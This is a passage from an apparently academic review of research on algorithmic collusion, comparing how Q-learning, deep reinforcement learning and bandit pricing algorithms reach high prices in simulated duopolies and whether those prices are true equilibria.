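### High prices without threats

Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated Q-learners in a Cournot market. The learners produced less than the competitive quantity, which raises prices, and they produced even less when they had no memory and ignored the future. Such firms can't punish rivals and have no reason to fear punishment, so something in the learning process itself must have raised prices.

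Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, isolated one such process. Two firms with a unit cost of 2 sell the same product and choose from 100 prices up to 10. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and firms with equal prices split it. The one-shot game has two equilibria: both firms charge 2.0282, or both charge 2.1291. At 2.1291 each firm earns 0.065, and undercutting by one step would earn only 0.028. At the next price up, 2.23, undercutting is more profitable than matching.

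The firms care only about current profit and have no memory, so each keeps one estimate per price. The estimates start at random values between 10 and 20, above the highest possible profit of 8, and each firm always charges the price with the highest estimate. At first, any price a firm charges earns less than its estimate, so the estimate falls and the firm goes on to try the other prices on the grid without any random experiments. Computer scientists call these high starting values optimistic initialisation.

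Asker and colleagues compared three ways of revising the estimates, with 100 simulations of each:

| Which estimates a firm revises | Lowest price | Median price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| All prices, using the profit each would have earned | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Other prices only where downward-sloping demand shows the estimate is wrong | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

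In one run of the first version, the firms settled at 8.89, where each earned about 3.45. Undercutting to 8.79 would have earned 6.79. But suppose a firm had tried 8.79 earlier, while its rival was charging less. It would have sold nothing, and at a learning rate of 0.1, each such failure would have cut its estimate of the profit from 8.79 by a tenth. Fifteen failures would lower the estimate from a starting value of 15 to about 3.1. Once the two firms happen to match at 8.89 and each earns 3.45, the price of 8.79 looks worse, so neither firm tries it again and learns that it would now earn more.

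The second version revises all the estimates after every period, so the estimate for undercutting rises as soon as undercutting becomes profitable. Revising them all requires a firm to know the demand function and see its rival's price. All 100 simulations reached 2.1291 within about 105 periods.

The third version needs only the quantity the firm sold. A firm that sells nothing at 6 can infer that it would have sold nothing at any higher price, so it lowers its estimates for all those prices at once. This makes high prices less attractive before both firms have had time to settle on one. The inference removed most of the price increase, although some runs still ended with prices as high as 3.84.

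So these firms charge four times their cost without any strategy that could count as collusion. The price can last because, as Xu and Zhao's analysis of memoryless learners shows, almost any common price can be a resting point when the learners don't experiment. The firms are failing to optimise, and a rival with a better algorithm could take the whole market by charging 8.79.

### Too little exploration

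Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue from simulations of an electricity market that if firms get stuck because they stop retrying other prices, more experiments should bring prices down. In the simulations, a few Q-learners operated batteries, buying and selling stored power and observing only past market prices and their own payoffs. They quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin show that imperfect exploration could produce these outcomes without any sophisticated strategy. They also find that a regulator can push the market towards better outcomes by making the agents learn in a decentralised way or by intervening while they learn.

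Their argument fits Asker and colleagues' market, where adding random experiments lowered prices. It fits the logit duopoly less well, because profits there tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and learning slow. With three firms, more exploration went together with a rise in the profit gain from 64% to about 75%. If high prices came only from too little exploration, both results should have gone the other way. These results aren't conclusive, since all these firms eventually stop experimenting, and a firm may need to retry a price after its rival's policy has settled.

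### Coupled estimates

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show that memoryless learners in a prisoner's dilemma can repeatedly return to cooperation, although they should learn to defect. This happens because the learners' estimates become statistically linked, a mechanism Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. It keeps working while firms continue to experiment.

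The earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm chooses a price of 1.925 or 1.473, shows how this can happen. Suppose the firms ignore the future and their estimates always match.

1. While both charge 1.925, the estimate for that price stays close to 0.338. The occasional experiment with 1.473 earns 0.368, so the estimate for 1.473 slowly rises.
2. When it overtakes the other estimate, both firms switch to 1.473 together. Each now earns only 0.223.
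3. The firms charge 1.473 in nearly every period, so its estimate falls fast. They rarely try 1.925, so its estimate hardly changes and still reflects the good times.
4. The estimate for 1.473 soon drops below the other one, and both firms return to 1.925.

Each firm learns a low value for the low price because both firms always charge it at the same time, and its value for the high price stays high because they charge that together too. Neither firm is threatening the other. Each firm's estimates mostly measure what happens when its rival charges the same price, and hardly at all what happens when only one of them changes its price.

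Whether this lasts depends on how much the firms explore. If each firm tries the price that looks worse in 10% of periods, then, averaging over the random experiments, the two estimates stay equal at about 0.314 and 1.925 is the favoured price about 95% of the time. If firms try the worse-looking price in 20% of periods, that resting point disappears and both learn to charge 1.473. Starting values also matter, because even at 10%, two firms whose estimates already favour 1.473 by a wide margin will keep charging it.

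Banchio and Mantegazza also found that cooperation appears when initial estimates are high and exploration is limited. Updating all the estimates at once removes the difference in speed that the mechanism relies on. An earlier version, *Adaptive Algorithms and Collusion via Coupling*, gives a condition that guarantees the coupling disappears. Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis focuses on learners that always share the same estimates, so it applies better to two copies of one program than to rivals using different programs.

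### Genuine or spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied to these findings by distinguishing genuine collusion, where firms keep prices high because they expect retaliation, from spurious collusion, where firms simply miss a chance to earn more. They accept that spurious collusion occurs but attribute it to optimistic initialisation, which Asker and colleagues used and their own main experiments did not.

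Their test uses Asker and colleagues' kind of market, with a unit cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 prices. One group of learners starts with optimistic estimates and never experiments at random. The other starts with neutral estimates and experiments at random with fading probability. Each setting ran 1,000 times:

| Learners | Optimistic estimates | Random experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Well above cost | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost |
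| One period of memory, very impatient | High | Competitive |
| One period of memory, patient | High | High, with over 80% of monopoly profit |

After a forced price cut, the patient learners that experimented at random punished the deviator. The optimistic learners that were impatient or had no memory did not punish it. When learners mixed the two methods, more random exploration brought prices closer to cost.

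This is good evidence that the high prices of memoryless and impatient firms depend on how they explore. It also casts doubt on one of the robustness checks from 2020, in which Calvano and colleagues started the logit learners with high estimates and switched off random exploration. Those firms learned to collude "almost perfectly", but the same procedure produces high prices without collusion.

The evidence for genuine collusion among patient firms is weaker than the table suggests. The reply gives only one exploration setting, $\beta=4\times10^{-4}$, which makes exploration fade a hundred times faster than in the detailed logit experiment. Learners without memory still try each price at random more than 150 times, which is plenty. With one period of memory, however, each entry in the Q-matrix would get only about 0.2 random visits on average, and Calvano and colleagues called four visits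 barely sufficient in 2020. If the firms with memory used the same setting, they learned most of their reactions from very little experience, and it would be surprising if those reactions were close to optimal.

The distinction between genuine and spurious collusion may also be too sharp, since a firm can punish price cuts and still miss a better policy. Asker and colleagues report that the updating rule still affects prices when firms are patient and can react to the past, and the 2023 reply notes that such firms can still collude genuinely when they update all their estimates at once. So in the same market, the learning rule could raise prices and the threat of retaliation could help keep them high.

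The forced price cut cannot separate these cases. A policy is a best response only if no one-period departure is profitable in any state the firm could bring about, including the states that arise during a price war. The test examines only departures from the long-run prices, and after the cut the deviator returns to its learned policy. Suppose that policy keeps the deviator's price low for five periods when an immediate return to 1.78 would have ended the war after one. The cut then looks unprofitable, although cutting the price and recovering quickly might have been profitable. Checking this requires computing the best policy against the frozen rival.

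## Testing whether the learned prices are an equilibrium

Once learning and exploration are turned off, the rival's policy is a fixed table. Anyone with both firms' tables can therefore compute exactly the most profitable plan against it, even if that plan lasts many periods and adapts to the rival's reactions.

### The exact best response

Let $\sigma_j(s)$ be the price that the frozen rival charges after last period's prices $s$. If firm $i$ charges $a$, it earns $r_i(a,\sigma_j(s))$ and the next state is the pair $(a,\sigma_j(s))$. Nothing here is random or unknown, so the highest value the firm can reach satisfies

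$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r_i(a,\sigma_j(s))+\delta\,V^*(a,\sigma_j(s))\Big]$$

in each of the 225 states. To solve this, start from any guess, compute the right-hand side for every state, and repeat with the new values. At $\delta=0.95$ each pass cuts the largest error by at least 5%, so about 270 passes reduce it a millionfold. Each pass compares 3,375 combinations of state and price, fewer than a million small calculations in all.

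The firm's value in state $s$ is $V^\sigma(s)$ if it keeps its learned policy and $V^*(s)$ if it plays a best response. The difference $V^*(s)-V^\sigma(s)$ is the best-response gain. It is zero in the states that play keeps visiting if the policies are a Nash equilibrium from those states, and zero in all 225 states if they are Markov perfect.

Now write $Q^\sigma(s,a)$ for the value of charging $a$ once and then returning to the learned policy. If the best plan passes through states $s_0,s_1,\dots$ and charges $a_0,a_1,\dots$, its gain is

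$$V^*(s_0)-V^\sigma(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t\Big[Q^\sigma(s_t,a_t)-V^\sigma(s_t)\Big].$$

This holds because $Q^\sigma(s_t,a_t)$ is the profit in period $t$ plus $\delta V^\sigma(s_{t+1})$, so the intermediate values cancel. Forcing a one-period price cut measures only the bracket for $t=0$, at one price. Trying every price in the states visited in normal play is more thorough, but still leaves out the states that the plan reaches after leaving the usual path.

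Small gains in those states add up. Suppose the first step loses 3% of the firm's value, as a forced cut typically does, and every later step adds 1.1%. The later steps are together worth $1.1\%\times0.95/0.05\approx21\%$, so the plan gains about 18%, even though its first step alone looks unprofitable.

A price war after a cut doesn't prove equilibrium either. *Artificial Collusion* gives an example with two prices, 1.925 and 1.473. Both firms charge 1.925 unless firm 1 has just undercut firm 2, in which case both charge 1.473 for one period. If we force firm 1 to cut its price, a price war follows, prices recover, and firm 1 has lost money. But firm 1 never reacts to a cut by firm 2, so firm 2 could undercut forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.3375, a gain of 9%. Forcing firm 2 to cut would have exposed this, so a price-cut test must at least cover both firms.

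### What the original experiment checked

Calvano and colleagues did look for profitable departures after each session. In their detailed experiment, they report, both firms were playing a best response in the visited states in 50.5% of sessions, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. The result depends heavily on how the session ended:

| Long-run prices | Share of sessions | Sessions in equilibrium on the visited path | Average loss |
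|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant price | 28% | 69% | 0.1% |
| Different constant prices | 37% | 66% | 0.1% |
| Two-period cycle | 24% | 29% | 0.2% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Sessions in equilibrium had an average profit gain of 85.4%, against 84.9% for all sessions, so the high profits did not depend on the sessions that failed the check. Equilibrium was rarer when the firms explored less, but the average loss did not exceed 1.2% at any setting. The firms did worse in states off the usual path, with an average loss of 1.8% over all 225 states, and their policies very rarely formed a subgame perfect equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues concluded that an opponent, however smart, has very little scope to exploit a trained algorithm.

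That conclusion requires the exact test, and it isn't clear that they ran it. They write that they computed each firm's true Q-values against the frozen rival and derived from them "the best responses to the rival's limit strategy", which describes the exact test. But they also say that the Q-values came from a system of linear equations, and the equation for a best response isn't linear because it contains a maximum. It becomes linear if the firm's own later prices are also fixed, for instance at its learned policy, but the solution is then $Q^\sigma$ instead of the value of the best plan.

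*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* takes the check to be of this one-step kind, and says that this is its own reading. The published description doesn't settle the question, but the reference to linear equations favours the one-step reading, as do the numbers below, which are hard to reconcile with an average loss of 0.2% on any other reading. If the check is one-step, then in 50.5% of sessions neither firm could gain by changing its price once and then going back to its old policy. The 1.8% average loss over all states would then matter more than it seems to, because a plan that gained 1.8% in every period would gain 36% in total.

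### Every pair of policies with two prices

With only two prices, this doubt does not arise because one can check all 256 pairs of policies. *Artificial Collusion* did this and found the three equilibria described earlier: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Its definition of equilibrium requires each policy to be a best response to the other in every state, which is stricter than the Nash condition on the visited path.

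The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations using the detailed experiment's learning rate and discount factor and $\beta=10^{-4}$. About 41% ended at win-stay, lose-shift, 3.6% at always defect and 2.4% at grim trigger. The other 53% did not end at an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged 1.925 in about 75% of the final periods, so many of the high prices came from pairs of policies that were not equilibria in this strict sense.

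More exploration helps only up to a point. The share of runs that reached one of the two cooperative equilibria was 1% at $\beta=10^{-2}$, 16% at $10^{-3}$, 46% at $10^{-4}$, 54% at $10^{-5}$ and 55% at $10^{-6}$. At the last setting, each firm tries each price at random more than 40,000 times in each of the four states, so a lack of data can't fully explain why the other runs didn't reach one.

Cooperation is hard to learn partly because the equilibria change while the firms learn. A rival that experiments often disrupts cooperation whatever the other firm does. At $\delta=0.95$, grim trigger is an equilibrium only once the exploration probability is below about 0.52, and win-stay, lose-shift only once it is below about 0.29. About half of all random experiments happen while always defecting is the only equilibrium, and about 71% happen before win-stay, lose-shift becomes one. Both firms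 then have to discover cooperation at about the same time, with fewer and fewer experiments.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

The exact test on 15 prices comes from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the logit duopoly for two million periods each, froze them, and solved the 225-state problem for each of the 2,048 firms.

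They first reproduced the familiar results. The average collusion index was 0.67. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old path in 98% of pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92%). On average, the deviator gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

By contrast, switching to the exact best response raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average (median 16.2%). Only 124 firms were already playing a best response, and both firms were doing so in only one pair.

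The gain is surprisingly large. If two firms charge 1.78, close to the average learned price, undercutting a rival that never reacts would raise profit from about 0.322 to 0.353, or just under 10%. The average gain against the learned rivals is larger, even though they do react. Some of the excess probably comes from cycles and from pairs with unequal prices, where one firm has more to gain. But a firm that starts from equal, constant prices of 1.78 can gain 17.5% only by steering its rival into states where the rival charges more than 1.78. The learned reactions away from the usual path are erratic enough to make this possible.

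The largest gain was 93.7%. No firm can earn more than about 0.427 per period on this grid, so the firm with this gain had been earning at most 0.220, slightly less than the competitive profit of 0.2229.

One objection is that the audit trained its firms differently from Calvano and colleagues. It stopped after a fixed number of periods and reset the market to a random state every 10,000 periods, whereas they let each session run until the policies stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs by the original rule. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in all five, and the average best-response gain was 10.4%. Longer training evidently removes part of the gap. Ten firms are too few to tell how much remains on average, but an average of 10.4% would be very unlikely if the true average loss were 0.2%.

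### Why prices recover

The audit also offers an explanation for the recovery after a price cut. Two frozen policies map each of the 225 states to exactly one next state, so from any starting point play must end at an attractor, meaning either a constant pair of prices or a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies (89%), every state led to the same attractor, so prices in those markets return to it after any disturbance.

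In 92% of their sessions, Calvano and colleagues had similarly found that play returned to the long-run prices from every state. They took this as a sign that the firms had learned to restart cooperation.

As a control, the audit repeated the test with tables of random numbers. These had 3.4 attractors on average, about what one would expect if each state led to a random other state. Prices returned after 70% of forced cuts, compared with 99% for trained pairs, and took about 14 periods to do so instead of 5. Since prices often return without any learning, their return is weak evidence of a strategy.

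The single attractor isn't evidence against punishment, though. Two firms that play win-stay, lose-shift also return to mutual cooperation from every state, and their policies are a Markov perfect equilibrium. Distinguishing the two accounts therefore requires measuring the best-response gain.

The price wars that follow price increases are similarly ambiguous. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, also found that some algorithms settled on outcomes worse than the competitive equilibrium and penalised departures from them. In the audit, when one firm raised its price to the monopoly level for one period, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. Such reactions are consistent with equilibrium, as Epivent and Lambin acknowledge, and hardly matter to a firm that never wants to raise its price.

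Some of the audit's other tests are less informative than they look:

- It placed each trained firm in a high-price state against a grim-trigger rival, and 77% undercut the rival within four periods. Until the firm cuts its price, however, a grim-trigger rival behaves exactly like one that never reacts. A frozen policy cannot distinguish them, so it can't hold back for fear of the trigger.
- It compared the firms' reactions with the one-shot best-response curve and found an average rank correlation of only 0.18. A firm that punished price cuts optimally would not follow that curve either.
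- It built two punishing policies by hand, one that forgives and one that does not, and stored them in the same kind of table. This doesn't show that Q-learning could find such a policy.

### Firms that trained apart

A firm that had learned a general rule for sustaining high prices should be able to use it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired firms from different training runs, with learning turned off, in 2,000 random matches. The collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and 7.4% of the matches ended with prices below the competitive level. The index was almost the same, 0.14, when the paired firms had learned the same long-run price.

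If both firms charge the same price, an index of 0.13 corresponds to a price of about 1.53 and a profit gain of about 22%. This is close to the initial drop to about 20% in the original rematching experiment, where the algorithms kept learning.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) already ran this test with frozen policies, using 20 prices and unit costs that varied between markets from 1 to 1.7. In training, firms earned 70–87% of the extra profit from monopoly pricing. When matched with a rival they had not trained against, in an otherwise identical market, they earned about the competitive profit on average, and letting prices settle did not raise it. If the new rival also had a different cost, the index fell by 72% on average.

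They traced the failure to behaviour away from the usual path. Two of their pairs had learned the same high price, but one pair returned to it from every state while the other had several attractors. When they matched one firm from each pair, play could end in several places, none of which was the price both firms had learned.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each firm see only its own last price. High prices still emerged in some markets, mainly those with higher costs, and barely changed after rematching. The researchers conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

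These prices are robust to a change of partner because each firm's price depends only on its own past prices. This also means that a firm can't punish undercutting. Its rival's best response is therefore the one-shot best reply in every period, so no price above the competitive level can be an equilibrium, apart from the effect of rounding to the price grid.

### Finer price grids

The audit also varied the number of prices while keeping the price range and the two million training periods fixed:

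| Prices on the grid | Entries in each firm's table | Average collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as support for their view that coordination weakens when the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. At the finest grids, however, the firms may have learned almost nothing, because with 200 prices there are four times as many entries as training periods.

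In the original design, each table starts with the values a firm would earn against a rival that prices at random. The best price against such a rival is about 1.58, which gives a collusion index of 0.23 or 0.24, the level firms reach on the fine grids. Pairs also barely differ on those grids, with a standard deviation below 0.003. If the audit's tables started from the same values, the firms in the last two rows are still following their initial estimates.

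Calvano and colleagues let learning run until the policies were stable and still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. If all firms charged the same price, with an index of 0.24, the profit gain would be only about 37%. The fine-grid result is therefore better evidence about the effects of short training than about whether firms can coordinate on a fine grid.

### Whether an approximate equilibrium is enough

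The collusive reading could be defended by testing for an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium instead of exact optimality, since human managers also miss profitable plans. But the tolerance has to be small enough to exclude firms that don't respond to each other's prices. Two firms that charge 1.78 whatever happens have a best-response gain of just under 10%. The average gain is 10.4% for the audit's five pairs with the longest training and 17.5% for its main group. A tolerance wide enough for the typical learned policy would therefore also admit the two fixed-price firms.

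The gain does not measure what a firm would earn by deviating in a real market, because calculating it requires the rival's complete table, which no competitor has, and assumes that the rival never changes it. A firm may not need the table to exploit its rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, one algorithm learned from experience to exploit rivals whose strategies were held fixed, using a plan more complicated than a single price cut. But a rival that continued to learn would start revising its table as soon as it was exploited, and could end up charging less than before.

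The main reply to the rematching results is that firms can relearn high prices if they keep training. Calvano and colleagues' rematched firms soon recovered most of their profit gain. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored fairly high prices, even without new exploration, although they judged it too slow to be practical. So a new competitor or a replaced algorithm might lower prices only for a while, and how long prices stay low matters more to consumers than whether the firms are in equilibrium. But the recovery does not support the claim that threats sustain the prices, because the retrained pair can be as far from a best response as the old pair was.

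The published version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026) accepts that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, though too slowly to matter to the firms. The two positions are closer than they appear in the debate. When firms choose between two prices, some runs certainly end in a collusive equilibrium. With 15 prices, the exact test has found one equilibrium in 1,024 pairs, and it covered only one demand specification and one discount factor.

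### Self-confirming equilibrium

If the learned policies are stable but not a Nash equilibrium, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest describing them as a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. Each player's strategy must be a best response to what the player believes the others would do, but those beliefs only have to be correct about situations that actually arise. A firm may wrongly expect a long price war after some sequence of prices and never discover its mistake, because it never tries that sequence.

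A Q-learning firm that has stopped exploring charges the price with the highest estimated value. If it charges the same price for thousands of periods against the same rival price, its estimate for that price converges to the true value, but its estimates for other states and prices can stay wrong indefinitely.

Self-confirming equilibrium fits the learners' beliefs less well. In Fudenberg and Levine's definition, a player has beliefs about the other players' strategies, whereas a Q-table contains only values. Its entries come from different points in training, when the rival was behaving differently, so there may be no single rival policy that would make them all correct. The audit uses the term as an interpretation and does not prove that it applies. The concept also doesn't predict a price, since every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, including the competitive one.

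The audit's summary, that high prices survive because the firms never try to deviate, is slightly too strong for the original experiment. The firms there tried every price in every state, about 20 times each by the designers' estimate. But when a firm tried a price through random exploration, its rival was also choosing its price at random about three quarters of the time, on average. The firms therefore learned how profitable undercutting was against a rival that was mostly experimenting, and they had nearly stopped testing by the time the rival's reactions had settled.

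## Other learning algorithms in the same markets

Instead of tabular Q-learning, a firm could automate its prices with a neural network, a simple rule that tries prices and keeps the profitable ones, or a language model. Researchers have tried all of these in markets like the ones above. The prices firms reach depend on the algorithm and on settings that differ between studies, so two studies of the same algorithm can report opposite results.

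### Neural networks in place of tables

Two neural algorithms, DQN and PPO, are common in this work. DQN is the deep version of Q-learning and trains on random samples of stored experience. PPO adjusts a policy's probabilities directly and limits how far each update can move them. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared both with tabular Q-learning in the logit duopoly with 15 prices. Each algorithm played against a copy of itself in 20 runs. The neural learners trained for 100,000 periods and the tabular Q-learners for a million. Over the last 10,000 periods, the profit gain was about 0 for PPO, 0.1 for DQN and 0.6 for tabular Q-learning.

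The two one-shot equilibria on this grid have profit gains of about −2% and 12%. Both neural results are therefore consistent with one-shot equilibrium play, and DQN's small premium may be due to rounding.

Rounding matters more in their markets with identical products, where customers buy from the cheapest firm, demand is $1-p$ and production costs nothing. DQN's profit gain was about 0.3, with or without a limit of 0.6 units on each firm's sales. But the 15 prices rise in steps of 1/14, and both firms charging 1/14 is an equilibrium that yields 27% of monopoly profit. With the limit, both charging 2/14 is also an equilibrium, because a firm that undercuts can't serve all the customers it wins. That equilibrium yields 49% of monopoly profit, so PPO's gain of 0.34 in the market with the limit doesn't show that prices were above every one-shot equilibrium.

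Deng and colleagues also froze tabular policies trained for a million periods and paired each with a new neural learner. The frozen firm kept charging about 1.75 to 1.80, while the newcomer settled near 1.60. At prices of 1.80 and 1.60, the logit formula gives per-period profits of 0.218 for the frozen firm and 0.363 for the newcomer. Each would earn 0.327 if both charged 1.80. Deng and colleagues conclude that neural methods adapt better, but the frozen firm could not adapt. The experiment is more useful as a best-response test. The newcomer earned about 11% more than it would have by matching its rival's price, which fits the audit's finding that Q-learners' policies are rarely best responses.

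### High prices in 50,000 periods

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, obtained high prices from a neural learner in the same logit duopoly. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains one network to estimate the value of each price and another to turn last period's prices into the mean and spread of a distribution, from which the firm draws its next price. The training objective rewards keeping some spread. The firm can charge any price in the range and maximises average profit per period without discounting.

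In 100 runs of 50,000 periods each, prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. The final profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. If a period lasts an hour, a run takes almost six years, which is still far less time than Q-learning takes.

Frick then froze the policies and forced one firm to deviate for one period to its best reply to the rival's last price. The deviation was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. Each test covers one firm, so deviating was unprofitable for both firms in at most 36% of runs. Of the unprofitable deviations, 83% stayed unprofitable when the firm repeated them for five periods.

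Passing this test is weak evidence of collusion, though. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of the deviations were unprofitable. Frick also averages the one-period gain from a profitable deviation over 100 periods, which makes it look smaller. Even without that averaging, firms had little to gain from undercutting. A profit gain of 30% corresponds to a common price of about 1.56, and the best reply to a rival that always charges 1.56 adds only 1% to profit. Two firms that charged that price without reacting to each other would therefore be close to an equilibrium.

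A map of one pair's policies provides better evidence. It shows two resting points, one near the Nash price and one at a high price. The pair returned to the high price after a small price cut but moved to the low price after a large one. This is closer to a trigger strategy than the behavior of most trained Q-learners, which have a single resting point. The high resting point was above the monopoly price, which Frick attributes to noise.

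### Limited stock and a deadline

Sellers of airline seats or hotel rooms have a fixed stock and a deadline for selling it. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, model such a market with two firms and logit demand. An episode lasts 20 periods, and each firm has 8,800 units to sell, an average of 440 per period. The state consists of last period's prices and the remaining stocks.

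At the usual Nash price of 1.473, each firm would sell 471 units per period, more than its stock allows. Undercutting would therefore win customers the firm can't serve, so the competitive price is higher. No formula gives the benchmark prices for this market, so Friedrich and colleagues computed them numerically. They treated an episode as a game in which each firm chooses all 20 prices in advance, and found a Nash price of 1.693 and a monopoly price of 1.925. By the logit formula, both firms sell exactly 440 units at 1.675, so the computed Nash price looks slightly high. Friedrich and colleagues prove that a solution to this game is also a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game. It need not be Markov perfect, because each firm follows its list of prices whatever its rival does.

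The deadline should also make collusion harder. Without stock limits, neither firm can punish a price cut in the last period, so both compete then. A price cut in the period before therefore can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

The learners followed this argument only partway. Pairs of PPO learners had an average index of 0.43 after 1,000 episodes, and pairs of DQN learners had 0.23 after 50,000. The index averages the two firms' profit gains and is lower when the same total is split unequally. Within an episode, the DQN firms raised their prices gradually and cut them near the end. They had apparently learned that nobody can punish a late cut, but not what this implies for earlier periods. Longer episodes raised the index, while tighter stock limits and slower learning lowered it. Tighter limits also raise the Nash price, so the lower index doesn't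 mean lower prices in that case.

Friedrich and colleagues describe the learned behaviour as reward and punishment, but in their forced-deviation test, a DQN firm that cut its price neither gained nor lost over the episode, while its rival lost 0.2%. Such a punishment barely deters deviation, and the test doesn't rule out more profitable ways to deviate.

### Two equilibria to choose from

Zai and Berry (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion*, give a small example in which DQN learners choose between two one-shot equilibria. Firms sell access to a shared resource that gets worse as more people use it, and they choose from prices of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With two firms, there is one equilibrium where both charge 0.05 and another where both charge 0.15. If the cost of congestion rises one for one with use, a firm earns 0.032 by matching a rival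 at 0.15 and 0.024 by undercutting it.

Learners without memory settled on a price of 0.15, the equilibrium that both firms prefer. Learners with memory sometimes charged more, and they reached about 0.35 in a run where exploration faded faster. With three firms, a firm that matches the others at 0.15 earns only 0.021, so 0.05 is the only equilibrium, and the learners charged it. Zai and Berry give only one example for some settings, so the effect of exploration in particular may not be general.

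### Why the neural results disagree

PPO had a profit gain of about 0 in Deng and colleagues' logit market. In Friedrich and colleagues' market the index was 0.43, and Frick reports that PPO exceeded 80% in the logit duopoly after only about 5,000 periods, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. The name of the algorithm therefore says little about the price. Several differences in design could explain the gap:

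- **Stopping rule.** Prices in Frick's and Friedrich and colleagues' runs fell before they rose, so a run that stops early can look competitive. Deng and colleagues chose the length of each run by observing when prices and profits seemed stable, and used no common test of convergence. Running longer can also undo collusion, because Frick found that firms tend to forget their punishments once the store of past experience fills with identical entries.
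- **Memory.** Longer memory lowered prices for Deng and colleagues' tabular learners but raised them for Zai and Berry's DQN learners. With 15 prices and three periods of memory, a Q-table has about 171 million entries, and the tabular firms had only a million periods to fill it. Networks can generalise across similar states instead.
- **Price grid.** A tabular learner treats 1.50 and 1.54 as unrelated options, whereas Frick's learners can move gradually along a continuous range. A coarse grid can also create equilibria with higher profits, as in the markets with identical products.
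- **Horizon.** Frick's firms care about average profit for ever, which gives future punishment its full weight. Friedrich and colleagues' firms care about 20 periods.

Nobody has varied these features one at a time across all the algorithms, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The studies also don't compute exact best responses, which would show whether the high prices are equilibria.

### Learners that compare average profits

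A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a list of actions and observes only the reward of the one it chose. It suits a seller who knows neither the demand function nor its rivals' plans. Bandit algorithms usually have no state, so firms that use them can't play a trigger strategy.

In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (preprint 2024), Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner prove a convergence result for mean-based algorithms. At any point in time, a mean-based algorithm almost never plays a price that would have earned clearly less on average than another price against the rivals' past prices. A version of Exp3, a well-known bandit algorithm, is mean-based.

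The proof eliminates prices in stages. Take two firms with identical products, zero costs and demand $1-p$, and suppose the highest price still in use is 0.50. A firm charging 0.50 sells only when its rival also charges 0.50, and then only to half the customers. Whatever its rival charged, it would do better by usually charging 0.45 and occasionally the lowest price. The average profit from charging 0.50 therefore falls clearly below that of another price, and both firms nearly stop charging it. The same argument then eliminates 0.45, and so on until only the lowest price is left. With linear demand, at most two neighbouring prices survive.

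Memoryless Q-learners can get stuck at high prices in such markets because their estimates for lower prices are out of date. A mean-based learner compares all prices against the same history, so it can't keep making that mistake forever.

The theorem does not give a speed of convergence, and the versions of Exp3 that it covers explore for too long to be practical. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner therefore simulated four popular bandit algorithms that are not known to be mean-based. They ran each algorithm for 250,000 periods with 21 prices in five duopolies, including two with logit demand, and repeated each experiment ten times. Three of the algorithms (epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a faster Exp3) ended near the Nash price.

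The exception was UCB, which reached high prices when it played against itself. UCB adds a bonus to the average profit of each price, larger for prices it has tried less, and charges the price with the highest total. Since this rule is nearly deterministic, two copies can try the same prices at the same time. Each then learns what a price earns when its rival charges it too, much as in the spontaneous coupling of Q-learners. The high prices varied a lot between runs. They mostly disappeared when UCB faced a different algorithm, and were lower with more than three sellers.

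### External regret and swap regret

Many bandit algorithms have regret guarantees instead. External regret compares a firm's profit with that of the best fixed price. If it vanishes for both firms, their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If swap regret vanishes for both, their play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* that this difference can determine whether high prices persist.

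Suppose two firms with zero costs compete for one unit of demand, the cheaper firm sells it, and equal prices split it. Prices lie on a fine grid up to 1. Now let both firms always charge the same random price $X$, with

$$\Pr(X>a)=\frac{1/e}{a}\quad\text{for } \tfrac1e\le a<1,$$

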